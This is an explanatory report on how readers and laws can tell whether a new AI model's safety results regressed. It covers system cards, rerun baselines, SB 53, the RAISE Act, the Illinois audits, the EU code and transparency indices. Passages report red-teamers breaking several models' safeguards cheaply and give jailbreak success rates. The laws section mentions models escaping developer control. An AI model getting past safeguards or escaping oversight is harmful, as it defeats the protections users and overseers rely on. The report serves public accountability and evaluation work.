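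For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, according to the outside summary of its card. Suppose the old combined score was 0.97 and the new scores are 0.99 for self-harm and 0.94 for disordered eating. If the old test had equal numbers of prompts on each subject, the comparable new score is 0.965, a slight decline. If 70% of the prompts were about self-harm, it is 0.975, a slight improvement. Readers can't tell which happened without knowing the old mix of prompts.

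A card may not cover the version that someone uses. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a card that covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking. For dangerous capabilities, Google judged Gemini 2.5 Flash by its tests of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, and Anthropic later did much the same with Claude Haiku 5.5. Relying on a stronger model's results is sensible for a capability threshold, but it wouldn't work for behaviour, because a weaker model can easily be worse at refusing harmful requests.

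### Independent checks

Outsiders can rerun some tests. AgentHarm and AgentDojo are public, so a researcher with access to both Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 could measure the change that xAI left out. The researcher would first try to reproduce xAI's Grok 4.20 scores of 0.30 and 0.33. If the results were close, the set-up would probably be similar to xAI's. The researcher could then run Grok 4.1 with the same system prompt, tools and grader, and publish the result for each task. Running the tests with and without a safety prompt would also show how much of the increase could be due to the settings.

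This only works while the old model is still available. The researcher also has to know exactly which model they are testing, since the same name can refer to more than one version. In August 2026, OpenAI was running one version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and an older one in Codex, its coding product. Results from an API also may not apply to an app. xAI reported that Grok 4 scored 0.60 on the virology test through the API and 0.71 in the web version. If a public test has ended up in a model's training data, the model may do better on it than on similar tasks it hasn't seen.

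Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's tests of gore, sexual content or self-harm, because OpenAI bases them on private conversations and doesn't release the prompts. Outsiders could write similar tests, and if Sol also did worse than the June update on those, that would support OpenAI's finding. A different result could just mean that the prompts were different.

Some organisations test models from several developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes one such project, in which FAR.AI, a research group, attacked the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but the group broke through the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Breaking through in Grok 4.5's weakest area cost $24.

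These results help readers interpret the developers' own scores. In the Grok 4.6 card, xAI reports that 0.73% of standard jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5. Even at that low rate, if each attempt had the same chance of success, an attacker would need about 137 attempts on average, which a program can easily make. (FAR.AI used its own attacks, so the two results aren't directly comparable.) But the project compared developers with one another, not new releases with old ones. To find regressions, FAR.AI would have to repeat the same attacks on each new model, and developers might by then have learned to block those particular attacks.

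Outside testers also examine finished products. In September 2025, Common Sense Media's *Google's Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated both the under-13 and teen versions of Gemini "High Risk". Three months earlier, Google had reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar to its predecessor on content policies, including child safety. Both findings can be true, because a product can be risky without having become riskier. Common Sense Media's rating is more useful than Google's comparison to parents deciding whether to let a child use Gemini, but they can't use it to judge whether the latest update made things worse.

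Developers often give outside testers access before release, but the results may not be public or may apply to a different version. xAI let outside evaluators test an early snapshot of Grok 4.20 for refusals and deceptive behaviour. The card doesn't include their findings, and the model may have changed before release.

Comparing saved copies of a card is easier than testing a model, and it can reveal corrected scores, missing charts and new wording. xAI has posted at least two versions of its Grok 4.5 card. The July 20 revision has no changelog, so readers would have to compare the files to find out what changed. A PDF is the best copy to save, since a text copy of a web page can keep the table captions and lose the scores. Saved copies are good evidence of what a developer claimed and when, but they can't show whether the claims were right.

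### What a reader may conclude

The conclusions in the table depend on the developer having run its tests properly and reported them accurately. Each conclusion applies only at the level of detail the developer reports. For example, a reader can't tell from a change in text safety as a whole how the self-harm results changed.

| What the card gives | What a reader may conclude | What remains unknown |
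|---|---|---|
| Status only | The model met the developer's minimum | Whether it did better or worse than the last model |
| Change only | Whether the result got better or worse on the developer's test, and by how many points | How often either model fails, and so whether failures rose slightly or tripled |
| Levels only | How often the new model failed on this test, in these settings | Whether it got worse, unless an earlier card used the same test, settings and grader |
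| Levels with a rerun baseline | Whether the result got better or worse, by how many points and in what proportion | Whether chance could explain the difference |
| All of these, with sample sizes | Whether the difference is larger than chance would usually produce, and how large a regression the test could have missed | Whether people using the finished product get worse answers |

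## What do laws and reporting standards ask developers to publish?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to publish safety information when they release a powerful model, and the EU has a code of practice with a similar purpose. The four mostly require summaries, and the state laws require them only for catastrophic risks. None of the four requires the sub-scores, rerun baseline and sample sizes that a reader would need to judge whether a release got worse. Some voluntary standards go into much more detail.

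### Which models and harms the laws cover

The three state laws use the same basic template, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They apply to "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer has extra duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

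California's law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

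Most of the regressions described so far fall outside this definition. For example, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to publish GPT-5.6 Sol's worse results on gore, sexual content and self-harm. Google's child safety result, reported only as a pass, also falls outside the definition.

Only one of the three chapters in the EU's code, on safety and security, deals with severe risks. According to the European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* page, this chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act. Signing is optional, and companies can show that they comply with the Act in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

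The table puts the same four questions to each instrument.

| Instrument | Must results be public? | Level of detail | Comparison with the previous model | What developers may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes, by the day of release | Summaries | Not required | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Yes, by the day of release | Follows California's template | Follows California's template | Follows California's template |
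| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028) | Yes, by the day of release | Summaries, in a machine-readable format | Not required | Same grounds as California, but auditors see the redacted parts |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | In part: a full report goes to the EU's AI Office and a summary to the public | High-level description | Not in the public summary | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

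### What counts as a summary

Under SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and any other steps they took to follow their own safety frameworks. They can include this in a system card. Smaller developers of frontier models must publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

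The law doesn't define "summary". Google's table for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gives a short explanation and "not reached" for each of five risk domains, would probably qualify. So would OpenAI's biology results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which give scores and thresholds for individual tests. California's legislature wrote in its findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary because some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient. But the law doesn't set a standard format, and it only encourages developers to match industry best practice.

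Developers also have some control over when they report. They must publish a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer's framework describes how it decides which changes are substantial. If a company set a high threshold, it could release several small updates, each slightly worse than the last, without publishing a new report.

The provision most likely to affect trend claims is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer called a new model's resistance to bioweapons requests "comparable" to the old model's when its own tests showed a large drop, a regulator could argue that the statement was misleading. The developer would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. That defence might cover a regression that the developer's test was too small to detect. A developer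 that says nothing about the trend has made no claim that could mislead.

New York now has much the same requirements as California. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that legislators replaced much of the original text with text from California's law. As in California, developers must publish their reports before or at release (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

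New York differs in that it is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The office might later be able to specify what a summary has to contain, although a developer could challenge a rule that went well beyond the act.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same summaries as California but adds that they must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then load the results of many releases into a database instead of copying them out of PDFs. However, a summary that contains only "not reached" would be no more detailed in machine-readable form.

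In the EU, the AI Office can see much more than the public. Companies that sign the code send the office a full report on each model, including the results of their risk assessments. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires them to publish a shortened version only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. If a company's comparison shows that its model is as safe as, or safer than, an existing reference model, it doesn't have to publish even that, so the public may see no results.

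### Redactions and audits

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. It must also keep the full version for five years. Illinois has the same rule.

The redaction rule applies only to information that was in the document to begin with. If a developer writes a summary without sub-scores, it hasn't redacted them, so it doesn't have to disclose that they exist or explain why they are missing. A developer that wants to hide a weak result can therefore do so more easily by summarising at a higher level than by redacting it.

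Audits could partly make up for this. From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

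The auditor decides whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, not whether the model is safe or has got worse. But the law bans misleading statements, and checking this properly would require the auditor to compare the published summaries with the test results behind them. That comparison would show whether "comparable" concealed a large fall. Checking only that each summary exists would take much less time but would not reveal such a fall.

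Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a short summary. The report has to include the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed, so readers should be able to tell what kind of audit it was. It doesn't have to include the number of sub-scores that fell. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's Attorney General can seek these penalties.

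No other US state has such a requirement in an AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). New York's legislators considered third-party audits in earlier drafts but left them out of the final act, MultiState reports.

### The fields in voluntary standards

STREAM, a 2025 standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological tests, is narrower in subject than these laws but much more specific. It covers how a test relates to a real threat, how the developer built and graded it, what the developer did to draw out the model's full ability, how the model and people performed, and how the developer interpreted the results.

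If two releases both reported the test size, scores and uncertainty that STREAM asks for, a reader could check whether the difference between their scores was more than noise. But STREAM asks for a comparison with people, not with the previous model, so the reader would have to find the older model's report and check that the developer hadn't changed the test. STREAM also doesn't cover everyday harms such as self-harm or hate, although most of its fields would work just as well for them.

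Evaluation Cards, which Reuel and colleagues proposed in June 2026, apply to tests of any kind. Each score has an address with up to five levels:

1. the family, a group of related tests
2. the composite, if the test is part of a combined index
3. the benchmark, a single test with its own dataset
4. the split, a part of that test, such as one type of harm
5. the metric, the rule for scoring answers

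Results at the split level could expose a regression inside a category. In the invented self-harm example, a separate score for long conversations would have revealed the fall. But the system collects results that developers and outside testers have already published, so it can't recover a split when the developer published only the average.

Evaluation Cards also carry four kinds of information about each result: whether other people could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports of it are comparable. The comparability check flags scores for the same model that differ by more than 5% and shows differences in the test settings that might explain the gap. This helps readers check a baseline score that has changed between cards. The threshold ignores sample size, so on a small test it can flag differences that are due only to chance.

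Few published results come close to meeting the standard. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of about 50,000 results lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the limit on answer length. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, the outsiders reported 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers reported none. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation in their 28-field scheme. Although nearly every record had a score, very few had the information needed to interpret it.

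The next table shows which fields would help a reader to spot a regression inside a category.

| What the reader needs | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| A score for each part of the category | Only if the developer reports each part as a test of its own | Yes, as a split |
| The previous model's score on the same test | No, the comparison is with people | Only if someone has published it |
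| Number of prompts and margin of error | Yes | Not among the basic settings |
| Grading method | Yes | Yes |

A developer that followed both standards would publish most of this. It would still need to rerun the old model, which neither standard requires of developers reporting a new one.

### What the transparency scores reward

Several groups score developers on how open they are. The scores differ widely because each group measures something different, and some groups give credit for covering a topic without checking how detailed the results are.

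Stanford CRFM's questionnaire about Gemini 2.5 Pro was part of its December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 indicators. Many of these concern training data, computing power and how people use the model. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, and xAI was joint last with 14. The drop partly reflects changes in the indicators and the list of companies, so it doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive. The index does reward detail in safety results, and Google got no point for its risk evaluations because it reported them in too little detail.

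*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation for five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model and 52 for information about evaluation. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% had anything on safety evaluation, and much of that was superficial.

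They then built a scoring system and applied it to 50 models. For each topic, a program searches the web for documentation, and three language models label what it finds "Detailed", "Mentioned" or "Absent", with the final label decided by majority. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total score and critical risks for 20%. Child safety tests, for example, are worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 116 of the 200 possible points.

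xAI came out near the top, at about 80%, in the same month that Stanford gave it 14 out of 100. Both scores could be accurate. Mamirov and colleagues look mainly for whether a company has documented a topic, and xAI's cards cover many safety topics in some form.

The labels can't distinguish between the kinds of safety reporting compared here. "Disallowed content" is a single topic worth 4 points, so a card with one overall score and a good description of the test could get the same "Detailed" label as a card with a score for every harm type. There is no topic for results compared with the previous model. The closest topic, "model version progression", is worth 1 point and belongs to the section on basic model details. A developer could therefore stop publishing sub-scores and baselines without losing any points.

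Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored promises instead of results. They assessed the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, mostly taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 50% if it covers it moderately well and 100% if it couldn't be better. One or two researchers gave the first scores and two others reviewed them. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.)

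Scores for transparency about evaluation results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to sharing summaries with the public, its staff and its board, and to notifying the authorities if a model needed stronger protections. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind, which did not commit to publishing its evaluation results, scored 43%.

These scores are a poor guide to how much a company publishes. Google later released 217 pages on Gemini 4 Argon without having promised to. xAI had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A promise of public summaries also earns credit whether the summaries give sub-scores or only say "passed". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. They excluded system cards partly because the level of detail varied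 so much, even between cards from the same company.

SB 53 requires developers to publish summaries of the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so if a framework has only vague thresholds, the summary can be vague too. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on setting numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. None scored more than 10% on setting numerical targets for safeguards, such as keeping the jailbreak success rate below 1%.

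Stelling and colleagues also scored all twelve companies 0% on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. SB 53 requires developers to describe the extent to which outsiders were involved in their assessments, but not to publish the outsiders' reports.

### Objections to requiring more detail

Writing detailed documentation takes staff time. Reuel and colleagues warn that checklists often make teams repeat work they have already done for a system card, which they say is one reason developers haven't widely adopted earlier forms. Requiring developers to rerun the old model whenever a test changes would also add computing costs.

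Supporters of the Illinois law reject the complaint about burden. Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency* quotes Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, who called risk assessments and incident reports "the baseline of accountability we already expect" from other high-impact industries. He was defending the bill as written, which doesn't require sub-scores. But adding them should take little extra work, because the state laws require summaries only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and those companies have usually run the sub-tests already.

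Software can do some of the remaining work. Evaluation Cards are filled in automatically from existing sources where possible, and a partly complete card is still valid. Mamirov and colleagues scored what companies had published about all 50 models for less than $3, though that doesn't include the cost of running the tests.

A company can fill in every field and still tell readers very little. Mamirov and colleagues accept that developers might try to raise their scores by concentrating on the topics with the most weight. They reply that their method gives more credit for substance than for bare mentions, and that a company that inflates its score will stand out when people compare it with its rivals or follow it over time. The first reply is only partly convincing, because a long description of a test can look substantial without containing a sub-score. The second depends on someone actually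 making those comparisons.

Reuel and colleagues do not give grades. Their system shows readers which fields are empty and lets them judge for themselves. Without grades, companies have no score to inflate, but they also have less reason to improve.

Asking for details that are hard to fake protects better against box-ticking. A company can write a paragraph about its "rigorous child safety testing" without revealing anything, but that is harder to do in a table with a row for each sub-test and columns for the old score, the new score and the number of prompts.

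Tests go out of date quickly, so a law that requires specific ones can too. If a law had named OpenAI's Connectors test for prompt injection, OpenAI would have had to keep reporting results from it after models had saturated it. Mamirov and colleagues make a similar argument against a single worldwide standard. They expect AI to develop faster than governments can agree, and they worry that the standard would settle at the lowest level everyone could accept.

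Legislators have tried to leave room for change. New York's new office can write rules without another act. Under the EU code, companies commit to using methods that are at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out a risk. From 2029, the Illinois agency in charge must recommend any updates to the law each year. California's Department of Technology must also make yearly recommendations, but only about the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers, not what a report must contain.

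The objection is strongest against rules that name particular tests. A rule could instead require developers to publish the sub-scores for whichever tests they use, and to run the previous model on any test they introduce. OpenAI could then have replaced Connectors as soon as it stopped being useful, and readers could still have compared the new model with the previous one.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient" because companies have already reported that their models could help people create biological threats, and have found criminals using them in cyberattacks. Publishing a regression doesn't oblige the developer to fix it, but without sub-scores, customers and regulators may not know that the regression happened.
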